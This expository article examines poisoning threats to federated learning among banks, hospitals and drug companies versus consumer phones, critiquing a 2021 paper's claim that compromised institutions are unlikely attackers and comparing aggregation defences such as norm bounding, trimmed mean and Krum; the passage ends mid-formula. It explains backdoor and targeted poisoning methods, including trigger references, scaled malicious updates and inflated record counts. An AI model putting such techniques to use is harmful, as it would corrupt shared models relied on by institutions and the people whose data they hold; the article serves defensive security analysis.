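# Poisoning threats in federated learning between institutions: how breaching a bank or hospital differs from compromising consumer devices

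## Federated learning among phones and among institutions

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold separately. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own machines and sends back only the changes, which a central server merges into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because people's photos and typed messages are useful for training but too private to collect. Google later used the method in its Gboard keyboard app, and Apple used it in its "Hey Siri" detector. Banks, hospitals and drug companies have since adopted it too, because confidentiality rules or competition keep them from pooling their records.

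Federated learning is designed to keep participants' data hidden from the server, which therefore cannot check whether a participant trained honestly on genuine records. An attacker who controls a participant, or merely tampers with its records, can push harmful changes into a model that everyone else will use. Researchers call this poisoning, and most have studied it by assuming that the attacker holds some fixed share of the participants, whatever those participants are. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) criticized this assumption and argued, among other things, that a takeover of a bank's or hospital's training system is unlikely. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how the training works and what sort of participant a bank is.

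### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Each participant, whether a phone or a whole organisation, is a *client*, and the party that runs the server is the *coordinator*. In Federated Averaging, the procedure of McMahan and colleagues, a round goes as follows.

1. The coordinator chooses the clients for this round and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters), written $w_t$.
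2. Each client $k$ trains the model on its own records. Starting from $w_t$, it adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the model's error on those records, often passing over the data several times. It ends with its own version, $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client reports back. What it contributes is its *update*, the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received: $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
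4. The coordinator averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more records.
5. The coordinator adds the average to the old model. The result is the new shared model, and the next round begins from it.

In symbols, if client $k$ has $n_k$ records and all the clients in the round together have $n$, then

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

McMahan and colleagues write the formula as an average of the clients' models rather than their updates, which is equivalent because the weights sum to one.

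Suppose three banks train a model together, weighting each bank's update by its share of the payment records. Bank A has 6 million records, Bank B has 3 million and Bank C has 1 million, so their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In one round, training raises a parameter by 0.10 at Bank A and by 0.20 at Bank B, but lowers it by 0.40 at Bank C. The shared parameter rises by 0.06 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.08. Bank C's change is the largest, but it lowers the result by only 0.04 because Bank C has a tenth of the records.

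Averaging the parameters of separate neural networks does not always give a network that works. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits, training each network on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every client starts each round from the same shared model.

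The coordinator combines updates using a formula called the *aggregation rule*. Researchers have proposed many "robust" rules that limit the effect of unusual updates, but when Shejwalkar and colleagues surveyed the field in 2021, deployed applications used only the plain average.

### What separates a phone from a bank

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) named the two main settings in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey by researchers from some two dozen institutions. *Cross-device* federated learning runs on consumer devices, while *cross-silo* federated learning runs among organisations, each of which is called a *silo* and takes part as a single client. The table shows the differences that matter for poisoning.

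| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | Up to about 10 billion | Roughly 2 to 100 |
| Clients in each round | A small fraction, typically 50 to 5,000 | Usually all of them |
| Reliability | 5% or more of a round's clients drop out | Almost always available |
| Identity | The coordinator cannot address a particular device | Each client has a name, and the coordinator can address it |
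| Continuity | A device probably takes part only once | A client can take part in every round and keep information between rounds |

Avent and colleagues estimate that training one model on phones typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, and draws on 100,000 to 10 million devices from a population that may be a thousand times larger. Most phones never take part in training a given model, and one that does sees a single snapshot, which is out of date by the next round. A bank in a consortium receives the current model every round, so anyone who controls the bank's training system can watch the model develop and adjust an attack during training.

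The other members also know who the bank is, have typically signed an agreement with it, and may compete with it. Avent and colleagues point out that rival firms may worry about free riders, who contribute little and receive the same model as everyone else. Silos often keep the finished model among themselves, whereas a phone maker usually wants to ship it to everybody.

A phone's data normally comes from its user, such as the messages they type. A bank or hospital holds records about thousands or millions of other people, none of whom is a client in the federation and most of whom don't know it exists. Customers create these records by making payments and patients by seeking treatment, and staff enter and label many of them. Far more people can therefore affect an institution's training data than can log in to its training system, whereas for a phone the two groups are nearly the same.

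The averaging formula applies to the usual case, in which several banks each hold complete records about their own customers. It does not apply when the data is divided by feature rather than by record. For example, a bank and a shop in the same town might hold different facts about the same customers and want a model that uses both. To train it, they exchange intermediate results of the calculation instead of whole model updates.

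### Two ways in, and what an attacker might want

Suppose Banks A, B and C are training a model to score payments for fraud. Each bank will block any payment that scores too high. An attacker wants to interfere and has found a way in through Bank C.

In *data poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the records on which Bank C trains, while the bank's software runs as intended. A fraudster could do this without breaking into any system, by opening accounts at Bank C and moving stolen money among them in payments that nobody reports. The bank labels those payments as legitimate, and training on them produces an update that makes the shared model slightly less likely to flag similar payments.

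In *model poisoning*, the attacker controls the training system. The attacker can replace the update that training produces with any numbers they choose, so the contents of Bank C's records no longer matter.

Model poisoning gives the attacker more power than data poisoning, which can only yield updates that some set of records would have produced. Training adjusts parameters by following gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a parameter changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain the difference using the function max(x, y), which returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to x is always either 0 or 1, because the output either equals x or doesn't depend on it. No falsified record can make that gradient 7, but an attacker who writes the update directly can set it to 7.

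The two attackers also differ in what they can see. Whoever controls the training system receives the shared model each round, like every other participant, but the fraudster with the accounts does not. Querying the finished fraud detector would not help the fraudster much either, at least in the systems that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, because the model in use there is separate from the model in training. They therefore assume that an attacker sets up data poisoning once, before training begins, but can adapt model poisoning from round to round. That assumption is reasonable for phones, but it may be too simple for a bank that retrains on new payments every month, since a fraudster with live accounts can keep adding records.

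The attacker's aim is separate from how they get in. An *untargeted attack* is meant to make the model worse in general. In the example, all three banks would start missing frauds and blocking honest customers, with no particular pattern. A rival payment company or a saboteur might want this. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a model which scores 78% to 82% when it could have reached 85% might arouse no suspicion, because nobody knows what it would have scored without the attack.

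A *targeted attack* is meant to cause errors only on chosen inputs. The fraudster might want payments into twenty particular accounts to pass as safe and everything else to work normally, so that no one investigates. A *backdoor attack* is meant to cause errors on any input that has a chosen feature. If the model learns to treat any payment with the reference "INV-7731" as safe, the fraudster can add that reference to any payment from any of the three banks for as long as the model stays in use. The feature can also be one that occurs in ordinary payments, such as a transfer of between 900 and 950 euros to an account less than a week old. Shejwalkar and colleagues call this second kind of backdoor semantic and the first kind artificial.

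Avent and colleagues put targeted and backdoor attacks in one class, and they doubt that even this class is sharply distinct from untargeted attacks. For example, a backdoor triggered by a feature that appears in every payment would ruin the model for everybody. For most purposes, the useful question is whether overall accuracy stays good, since the members of a federation will check that first.

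An attacker can pursue any of these aims through either data poisoning or model poisoning. To plant the "INV-7731" backdoor by data poisoning, the fraudster needs many fraudulent payments with that reference to enter Bank C's records as legitimate. In model poisoning, the attacker privately trains a copy of the model on such payments and sends the resulting update in place of the real one, perhaps after enlarging it.

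### Secure aggregation

Updates reveal less than raw records, but they still leak information. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a keyboard model in which certain parameters change only if the user has typed a certain word, so anyone who inspects the update can tell which words the user recently typed. The paper's remedy is *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic procedure that shows the coordinator only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret list of random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Every masked update looks like noise, but the random numbers cancel when the coordinator adds all the updates together. The coordinator can still weight each client by its number of records, because each client can multiply its update by that number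 before masking it. The coordinator then needs only the sum of these weighted updates and the total number of records.

Phones complicate this by dropping out halfway, which leaves some masks uncancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have clients distribute encrypted fragments of their secrets in advance, so that the remaining clients can help the coordinator remove the leftover masks. Their protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the clients. Using a mask for every pair also takes a lot of computation when there are many clients. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later protocol that pairs each client with only a few neighbours, which cuts the server's work from order $N^2$ to order $N \log N$ for $N$ clients. The saving would hardly matter with a dozen banks.

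This privacy makes poisoning harder to defend against. Avent and colleagues note that these protocols cannot enforce that a client's input is well formed. If Bank C sends an extreme input, the coordinator sees an odd total but cannot tell which bank caused it.

### The federations that institutions have built

Recent institutional federations sit towards the low end of the range of 2 to 100 clients, and several of them are still experiments.

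In September 2025, Swift, the cooperative whose messaging network connects more than 11,500 financial institutions, reported a trial in which 13 international banks used federated learning to train a model to detect anomalous payments (Swift, 2025). The model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. However, all ten million transactions were artificial and the model ran in a test environment, so the result is weak evidence about real fraud. Swift planned to add more banks and then run a second phase on real transactions. According to Finextra's *Google Cloud joins with Swift in fight against fraud*, Swift was to hold the central server, Rhino Health was to supply the federated learning platform, and the consultancy Capgemini was to integrate it, so even a federation of banks depends on firms that are not banks.

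Federated learning in banking has also gone beyond trials. Shejwalkar and colleagues list credit-risk prediction at WeBank, a Chinese online bank, among the applications running in 2021.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype language model that the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, trained together because commercial models often answer their specialised questions badly. After each phase of training, NVIDIA's open-source federated learning software, NVFlare, collects the three sets of parameters for averaging and sends the result back. A memorandum of understanding between the laboratories' computing executives sets the terms for exchanging the parameters. In the long term, the laboratories aim to train and retrain models on classified data.

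Among the recent cases, drug companies have come closest to using federated learning regularly, with repeated runs on real data that they care about. Apheris, a Berlin company, runs federated networks for them, including one for structural biology with nine pharmaceutical companies as members. Five of them (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) completed a joint training run on 20,167 confidential structures of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, as Inc. Russia reported in September 2026. Apheris' *AISB Network Launches AISB Bind to Improve Prediction of How Molecules Bind* reports that the share of high-quality predictions rose from 36% to 52%, and that the joint model beat every version that a single company had tuned on its own data. A second run, on how tightly molecules bind, began in September 2026 with four companies, three of them from the first run,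 and should deliver its models in early 2027. Apheris hosts the network and runs the training, and each member takes the finished model to use and adapt on its own systems.

Other Apheris projects are at earlier stages. Tech.eu's *Berlin’s Apheris and Ginkgo bring pharma giants together to train AI* (2026) reports that an antibody consortium has started with four founding companies and expects its first dataset by early 2027. Deutsche Telekom, whose subsidiary T-Systems provides the computing, describes an Apheris network that links several hospitals and covers more than 50,000 patients. Apheris says researchers can already run analyses across it. The published example of training is a smaller feasibility study from 2025, in which a model learned to outline multiple sclerosis lesions from 512 brain scans at three clinics. Under the new arrangement, hospitals will train models locally and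 send the parameters to a T-Systems cloud in Germany, where Apheris will combine them using the same NVIDIA software as the weapons laboratories.

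## The argument that hacked institutions are an unlikely threat

Anyone who tests a poisoning attack has to decide how many clients the attacker controls. By 2021 the leading papers on attacks assumed up to 25%, and papers on defences up to 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. They argue that few real attackers resemble this one, and that much of the work on elaborate defences addresses a problem that deployed systems don't have. Two of the four authors, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, worked at Google, which runs Gboard. Their view of institutions developed from this argument about phones and relies on some of the same assumptions.

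### What an attacker wants, knows and can do

A *threat model* is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Shejwalkar and colleagues break it down into seven choices with two options each.

| | Choice | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Kind of harm | *Integrity*: get something past the model while it works normally. *Availability*: make the model fail its ordinary users |
| | Inputs affected | *Discriminate*: a small or specific set. *Indiscriminate*: all or most |
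| | Wrong answer | *Specific*: one the attacker chooses. *Generic*: any |
| Knowledge | Shared model | *Whitebox*: the attacker sees its parameters and outputs. *Nobox*: the attacker sees neither |
| | Clients' data | *Full*: everyone's. *Partial*: only that of the clients under attack |
| Capability | Access | *Model poisoning*: alter the update. *Data poisoning*: alter only the records |
| | Timing | *Online*: keep adapting the attack during training. *Offline*: set it up once, beforehand |

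In these terms, the fraudster with the "INV-7731" backdoor wants an integrity violation, while the saboteur wants an indiscriminate, generic availability violation.

Shejwalkar and colleagues study only the saboteur's untargeted attack, because it harms every client, can go unnoticed for a long time, and is harder to carry out than a backdoor. In an appendix, they acknowledge that simple data poisoning with false labels can plant a backdoor even in a system with state-of-the-art defences, whereas false labels used for an untargeted attack have no effect even on a system with no defences. Their conclusions therefore apply only to saboteurs and should do little to reassure a bank that worries mainly about fraudsters.

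### Why they keep two combinations out of eight

After fixing the attacker's objective, Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker can read only the data of the clients under attack, because reading every client's data would be unrealistic. That leaves three choices with two options each, or eight combinations, of which they keep two.

| The attacker alters | Sees the shared model? | Adapts during training? | Their judgement |
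|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | No | No | Impossible, since control of the training system reveals the model |
| Updates | No | Yes | Impossible, for the same reason |
| Updates | Yes | No | Unreasonable, since adapting makes the attack stronger |
| Updates | Yes | Yes | **Practical** |
| Records | No | No | **Practical** |
| Records | No | Yes | Impractical, since the attacker can't adapt to a model they can't see |
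| Records | Yes | No | Unreasonable, since this attacker could alter updates instead |
| Records | Yes | Yes | Unreasonable, for the same reason |

The two cases judged impossible are impossible in any setting, but the judgement on attackers who see the model and alter only records depends on how cross-device training uses phones. Only a few phones receive the current model in each round, so an attacker who wants to see it regularly must break into a great many of them. An attacker who has done that can write the updates directly and has no reason to alter records.

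A bank receives the model in every round, but some of the people who can see it may not be able to change the training code. An analyst, for example, might be able to open the current model and correct the labels on payments, but have no other access. They could work out which false labels would do the most damage and revise them as training went on. Shejwalkar and colleagues never consider this attacker. Their objection to blind adaptation also doesn't apply very well to the fraudster with live accounts, who learns something every time the bank blocks a payment or lets it through. At least three of the six combinations they discard should be reconsidered when the clients are institutions.

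### Realistic numbers

Shejwalkar and colleagues then compare the numbers they consider practical with those in earlier papers on untargeted poisoning.

| | What they consider practical | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and attack | Data or model poisoning of phones; data poisoning of institutions | Model poisoning of institutions |
| Number of clients | 1,000 to 10 billion phones; 2 to 100 institutions | 50 to 100 |
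| Clients in each round | A small fraction of phones; all institutions | All |
| Share under attack | At most 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning | 20% to 50% |
| Records per honest client | 50 to 1,000 on a phone; no figure for institutions | 50 to 1,000, though the setting is cross-silo |
| Poisoned records per attacked client | Up to 100 times the honest average | About the honest average |

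They are more generous to the attacker than their predecessors in one respect, because they allow a data poisoner up to 100 times as many records as an average honest client has. For phones, the cap reflects how much data a device can process in the short time a round takes. When the poison comes from an institution's individual customers or patients, the cap reflects the institution's ability to notice and discard a contribution that is far too large.

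The right-hand column shows an odd mix of institutional and consumer-device settings. Earlier papers simulated 50 to 100 clients that all take part in every round, as in a federation of institutions, but gave each client about as much data as a phone holds. They also let the attacker write the updates. If Shejwalkar and colleagues are right, the field had concentrated on model poisoning in federations of institutions, the one combination that hardly ever arises.

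The share of clients under attack is the most important number, but no institutional federation can have a share as small as 0.01%, the limit for model poisoning. One compromised member in a federation of 100 is 1% of the clients, a hundred times that limit. In Swift's trial with 13 banks, one would have been nearly 8%. The share is therefore either zero or far above the limit, so the case that hacked institutions are an unlikely threat depends entirely on the separate argument that no member will be compromised.

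### What it takes to control many phones

The argument about phones is mostly based on cost. An attacker could buy cheap phones for about $25 each and *root* them (take full administrative control). For a service with a billion installations, controlling 0.01% would take 100,000 phones and cost $2.5 million. Controlling the 25% used in earlier attack papers would cost over $6 billion.

An attacker who doesn't want to buy phones needs a *botnet*, a network of other people's infected devices under remote control. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider two ways to get one. The attacker could pay for access to an existing botnet, which would need to be large and still undetected, and to give administrative control of each device. Or the attacker could build one by compromising a popular app or a software development kit (SDK), a package of code that developers include in their apps, and then using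 unpatched security holes to gain lasting control of the phones.

The attacker then has to stay hidden. Google's Play Protect scans Android devices for malicious apps. In 2021 Google also offered SafetyNet, an *attestation* service that let an app's server check whether a phone was genuine and its system software intact. A crudely rooted phone fails such a check. Google has since replaced SafetyNet with a similar service, Play Integrity.

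An attacker with a hidden botnet still has to make it produce poisoned updates. The app that does the federated training changes with each release, and the training tasks change even more often. The attacker would need skilled engineers to reverse-engineer each new task and keep the malicious code working alongside the app.

Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that anyone with such a team would use it for poisoning. The same access would let the attackers steal passwords, take over accounts, commit advertising or bank fraud, or extort money with ransomware. They could also change the app on the infected phones so that it behaves as if its model were poisoned. That alternative is weaker than the others, because it affects only the phones the attackers control, whereas a poisoned model reaches every user. But the general point about money is persuasive, since it is hard to see why anyone would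 pay millions of dollars to make keyboard suggestions slightly worse.

They do describe one attacker who might plausibly control more than 10% of the phones, an insider at the company that makes the app. But that insider could probably also take over the coordinator's server, and most of the literature assumes that the server is honest. They also set aside attackers who register huge numbers of fake clients, arguing that a company that can't stop millions of fake accounts should fix that before it deploys federated learning.

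### Where 0.1% and 0.01% come from

All this shows that controlling phones is expensive, but not that an attacker will stop at 0.01% of them, and Shejwalkar and colleagues don't calculate their limits from the costs. Their limit for data poisoning is ten times higher because that attacker doesn't have to break into the phone's software. They credit both figures to a document from a 2020 Google workshop on federated learning and to Kairouz and colleagues' 2019 survey, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, and say their ranges come from published surveys and discussion among experts. The figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates by people who knew such systems well.

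A percentage is also an awkward way to express a limit that comes from cost, because the attacker pays per phone and the share a given budget buys depends on how many phones there are. Shejwalkar and colleagues count anything from 1,000 to 10 billion clients as cross-device. With 10 billion clients, 0.01% is a million phones and costs $25 million. With 10,000 clients, it is a single phone, and doubling the share costs another $25. The 0.01% limit suits a service the size of Gboard but is far too low for a small one.

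### What botnet operators have managed since

Criminals have assembled some very large collections of Android devices. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes one with more than 1.3 million set-top boxes. Google concluded with high confidence that their manufacturer, Videostrong, had deliberately built in a backdoor and sold criminals access to it. The buyers loaded their own software onto the boxes to commit advertising fraud, install more malware, or run *residential proxies*, which relay a paying customer's internet traffic through a home connection. Google and its partners took down the servers used by the buyers' software, which they expected would also cut off at least 10 million other infected devices.

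XCPE comes close to the rented botnet that Shejwalkar and colleagues had in mind. According to Business Standard's *Explained*, its operators had system-level access, so they could run commands, install apps without the owner's knowledge and switch off Play Protect. Some of the boxes carried Google's certification, because Videostrong exploited a gap in the testing process and installed the malicious code after a box first started up. Attestation, which checks that a device runs its maker's approved software, is of little use when the maker is the attacker.

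Other botnets relied on devices with hardly any protection. The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB* (2026) reports that the most affected devices included unofficial smart TVs and set-top boxes. At least 67% of the botnet's devices had a debugging interface that was on by default and required no password. Luis A.'s *Google golpea a NetNut, una red proxy que usaba millones de dispositivos* (2026) reports that NetNut, a proxy network Google disrupted in July 2026, had at least 2 million devices, many of them televisions and streaming boxes. HotHardware's *Sinister BADBOX Malware Infected Over 1M Android Devices, Is Yours One?* describes an earlier botnet of more than a million uncertified devices, most of which left the factory already infected.

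Each of these botnets has more than ten times the 100,000 devices that make up 0.01% of a billion. But this comparison overstates the threat, because only devices that train the target model count towards that share, so a hacked television box doesn't help poison a phone keyboard's model. Uncertified devices should also fail an attestation check if the coordinator requires one.

The largest case involving phones is IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy company whose network Google disrupted in January 2026. Jacobs, in *Google dismantles massive proxy network*, puts the network at over 9 million Android phones at its peak, but Google, as quoted in FutureFive's *Google disrupts IPIDEA's global hijacked device network* (2026), mentions only "millions of devices" and includes set-top boxes and desktop computers. IPIDEA reached them through an SDK in more than 600 apps, much like the compromised SDK that Shejwalkar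 and colleagues imagine. Nine million phones would be 0.9% of a billion, or ninety times their limit for model poisoning.

However, the IPIDEA code used only ordinary app permissions. Android keeps apps separate, so a game that contains a proxy SDK can relay traffic but can't rewrite the updates that a keyboard app computes. To do that, the attacker would have to use a security hole to break out of the game, or get the SDK into the app that does the training. Google could also act quickly once it knew about the code. FutureFive reports that certified devices remove the affected apps and block attempts to reinstall them.

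Attackers can gather enough devices to exceed the limits, but the devices they control most completely rarely train valuable models. The limit of 0.01% looks reasonable for certified phones in a very large service, but doubtful for televisions and cheap gadgets. If a company trained a model on 100 million set-top boxes and XCPE's 1.3 million were among them, the attacker would fully control 1.3% of the clients.

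The evidence on motive clearly favours Shejwalkar and colleagues. The operators of these networks made their money from proxies, advertising fraud and attacks that flood websites with traffic, as their argument implies, and none of the reports mentions federated learning. Kimwolf's operators charged as little as $1,400 a month for unlimited bandwidth. That price is a poor guide to what a poisoner would pay, because it covers relayed traffic and gives the buyer no control over the devices. It does suggest that demand for hijacked devices is steady enough that the operators don't need to look for unusual uses.

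### The argument about institutions

Shejwalkar and colleagues give no prices or separate limits for banks and hospitals. Their argument, made in one paragraph and a short note, can be restated as five premises and a conclusion.

1. To poison the shared model through its updates, an attacker must completely control a client's training system. *This is argued: it follows from what model poisoning is.*
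2. The attacker must keep that control for a long time, because the attack has to continue and adapt from round to round. *This is argued, from their choice of online attacks as the only practical kind of model poisoning.*
3. The clients are large organisations that have signed contracts and whose software professionals maintain. *This is assumed. They cite nothing for it.*
4. Poisoning would require either several parties who collude and risk a breach of contract, or one party who hacks and risks criminal liability. *This is assumed.*
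5. Large data breaches are not counterexamples, because they are brief and allow intruders only to steal information, without changing the infrastructure. *This is cited, to three news stories.*
6. Therefore break-ins of the necessary kind are unlikely in practice, and model poisoning is not a practical threat among institutions.

The premise that an attacker needs lasting control makes the argument depend on how intruders behave, and it is weaker than it looks. Elsewhere in the paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an attack on a coordinator that uses the plain average, in which the attacker multiplies one malicious update by an enormous number, such as 10<sup>20</sup>. A single such update ruins the shared model, so the attacker needs control for only one round. The members would notice at once and could go back to the last good version. A saboteur who wants to do damage unnoticed has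 more reason to stay, but even then "a long time" means no longer than the rest of the training run. The paper offers no evidence on whether intruders stay inside banks and hospitals for that long, beyond the remark about data breaches.

The sources for that remark are weak. Their headlines, such as NBC News's "Billion Passwords Stolen: Change All of Yours, Now!", are about huge collections of stolen passwords, and none mentions a bank, a hospital, or how long an intruder stayed in a system. Passwords are also an odd example of harmless theft, since people steal them to log in to accounts.

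Professional maintenance surely makes an institution harder to break into than a set-top box with an open debugging interface. But even if bank security were vastly better than phone security, the institutional attack could still be easier overall because it requires only one break-in. An attacker who wants 0.01% of a billion phones must succeed 100,000 times, or find one flaw that works on all of them. To compromise one member of a 13-bank federation, the attacker can choose the bank with the worst security.

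The choice between collusion and hacking leaves out the simplest case, a single member that poisons its own updates. It already runs its own training system, so it doesn't need to hack anybody or find an accomplice. It alone would risk a breach of contract. Anyone who breaks into a bank risks criminal liability, whatever their purpose, so that risk doesn't explain why intruders who accept it for money or secrets would refuse it for poisoning.

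The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that an attacker must breach the institutions one at a time. Several federations in use rely on an outside company for software or hosting, and an attacker who broke into that company might reach many members at once.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' best point about phones is that an attacker could profit more by using the same access in other ways. They don't repeat it for institutions, though it would support their case. An intruder with deep control of a bank's systems could move money or demand a ransom, and most would surely prefer that to degrading a model. The exception is an attacker who profits from the model's errors. If thirteen banks share a fraud detector, an intruder at one of them could weaken fraud detection at the other twelve, which stealing from the first bank would not do. That attacker would want a targeted or backdoor attack,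 and the paper excludes both from the start.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also state their conclusion more strongly as the paper goes on. In the introduction, they consider model poisoning unlikely to be a major risk to federations of institutions. In the summary of the section on institutions, they call it "not practical". They give the same reasons in both places, and those reasons support only the milder claim. Because they ruled out model poisoning, they tested institutions only against poisoned records from the institutions' customers and other users.

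### How later papers used the argument

Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in their overview *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, suggest that security is a lesser problem among institutions than among phones because adversaries are less likely to compromise organisations. They cite Shejwalkar and colleagues as having conducted comprehensive experiments and found that poisoning has a minor impact on cross-silo learning. That is a fair description of the work on data poisoning, but Shejwalkar and colleagues ran no cross-silo experiments on model poisoning and gave only the paragraph of reasoning above. A reader of the overview would naturally conclude that someone had tested hacked institutions and found them harmless.

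In *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, Bi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect spam text messages and malicious Android apps, both across simulated phones and across 20 simulated organisations, and measured how well the models withstood untargeted poisoning. Early in the paper, they say malicious clients are less likely among organisations than among phones. Their threat model treats model poisoning as possible only in the cross-device setting, on the grounds that the organisations are trusted and under contract and that their servers "should be well protected". They therefore ran their model-poisoning attacks only on the phones.

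They also limited the share of clients under attack to 5% for data poisoning and 1% for model poisoning. They describe these limits as aligned with recent work on practical attacks, but the work they cite appears to be *Back to the Drawing Board*, whose limits are 50 and 100 times lower, respectively. In their federation of 20, the 5% limit allows exactly one poisoned member. When that member flipped the labels on all its records, the spam model lost 0.06 percentage points of accuracy and the malware model lost no measurable accuracy. The 1% limit would allow only a fifth of a member in the same federation, so it would have excluded a hacked organisation from the experiments even without the appeal to contracts.

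Bi and colleagues depart from the earlier taxonomy by assuming that a data poisoner can see the shared model, because it is easy to infer from the updates or from local training. This is one of the combinations that Shejwalkar and colleagues had discarded, but it is the more realistic assumption for an institution.

Other papers take more moderate positions. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) presents a fake-client attack but acknowledges that it and existing attacks are harder to apply to federations of institutions, which often verify their members before training begins. It treats a realistic threat model for such federations as an open problem. *XFED* (2026) rules out attackers who coordinate several compromised institutions but still regards model poisoning without such coordination as a significant threat to federated learning.

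## How much influence one phone or one institution has

Suppose one attacker controls the training system at one hospital in a federation of five. Another controls 0.01% of the phones that train a keyboard model, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning. Both can send the coordinator any update they like, but the hospital attacker has far more influence.

If the coordinator picks 50 phones at random for each round, the chance that all 50 are uncompromised is $0.9999^{50}$, or about 99.5%. Roughly one round in 200 includes a compromised phone, which comes to two or three rounds in a training run of 500, while the hospital takes part in all 500. The damage the attacker can do in each of those rounds depends on the coordinator's aggregation rule.

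### Why a plain average sets no limit

In the earlier example with three banks, Bank C has a weight of 0.1, and the shared parameter rises by 0.08 when Bank C sends its honest change of −0.40. If an attacker at Bank C sends −11.2 instead, the parameter falls by 1. A small weight doesn't protect the other banks, because the attacker can compensate by sending a larger change.

Choosing different weights doesn't help either. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no linear combination of updates (a sum with fixed weights) can tolerate even one *Byzantine* client, which is one that may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction.

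The attacker can also use this influence to target specific samples. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe an experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues in which a single attacker made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify one chosen sample every time.

### Norm bounding and the size of each push

The simplest remedy is to limit the size of each update. An update is a list of numbers, and its length, or *norm*, is the square root of the sum of their squares. In *norm bounding*, the coordinator sets a limit τ and shrinks any update longer than τ to length τ without changing its direction. If τ is 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The coordinator then averages the updates as usual.

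With equal weights, it is easy to work out how far each attacker can push the model.

| | 0.01% of phones, 50 per round | One of five hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that include the attacker | 0.5% | 100% |
| Largest shift in such a round | τ/50 = 0.02τ | τ/5 = 0.2τ |
| Expected shift per round | 0.0001τ | 0.2τ |
| Total over 500 rounds | 0.05τ | 100τ |

The hospital gives its attacker 2,000 times as much influence. The totals are upper limits because they assume the attacker always pushes in the same direction and honest clients never undo the damage. In practice, honest training pulls the model back. But honest updates tend to shrink or cancel out as the model settles, while the attacker can keep sending full-length updates.

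The expected shift per round is the attacker's share of the clients multiplied by τ. To match the hospital, an attacker using phones would need to control 20% of them, or 200 million for a service with a billion installations. A test with "20% compromised clients" could therefore represent one breached hospital or 200 million compromised phones.

The hospital's advantage shrinks as its federation grows, from 2,000-fold with five members to a hundredfold with 100.

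### When clients report their own size

These figures assume equal weights, but Federated Averaging gives more weight to clients with more records, and each client reports its own record count. Suppose each of the five hospitals has 10,000 records, but the compromised one claims 360,000. Its weight rises from 20% to 90%. Norm bounding limits the length of the update but not its weight, so the largest shift per round rises from 0.2τ to 0.9τ.

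In *BackFed*, a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give every client the same weight for this reason. They also point out that results are hard to compare because some papers test the weighted average and others the equal one. Equal weights have a drawback when institutions differ in size. Bank C holds a tenth of the records in its federation but would get a third of the influence, which makes the smallest member an attractive target for an attacker.

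A company that trains on phones can cap the number of records it credits to each one, because no phone holds very many. Hospitals and banks legitimately differ in size by large factors, so a cap low enough to limit a member that exaggerates its count could also reduce the influence of the largest honest member. But because there are few of them, they could agree on fixed weights in advance and audit the record counts. Secure aggregation, at least in its basic form, undermines this safeguard because the clients apply the weights themselves and the coordinator can't see whether each one used the agreed weight.

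### Trimmed mean and Krum in small groups

Two other well-known rules compare the updates with one another and discard the outliers.

To compute a *trimmed mean*, the coordinator sorts the clients' values for each parameter, drops the *m* largest and the *m* smallest, and averages the rest, where *m* is the number of attackers it expects. Suppose training at four honest hospitals changes a parameter by 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and an attacker at a fifth sends 1,000. With *m* = 1, the coordinator drops 1,000 and 0.02, and the other three values average 0.04. The four honest hospitals alone would have averaged 0.035, so the attack shifted the result by only 0.005.

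The attack has more effect when the honest hospitals disagree. If their values are −0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, their average is zero, and the same attack moves the result to 0.13. With *m* or fewer attackers, the result can't move outside the range of the honest values. But that range may be wide when the hospitals have different patients, and in a group of five each value has a large effect on the result.

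*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares whole updates instead of single parameters. If there are *n* clients and up to *f* of them may be malicious, the coordinator gives each update a score:

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

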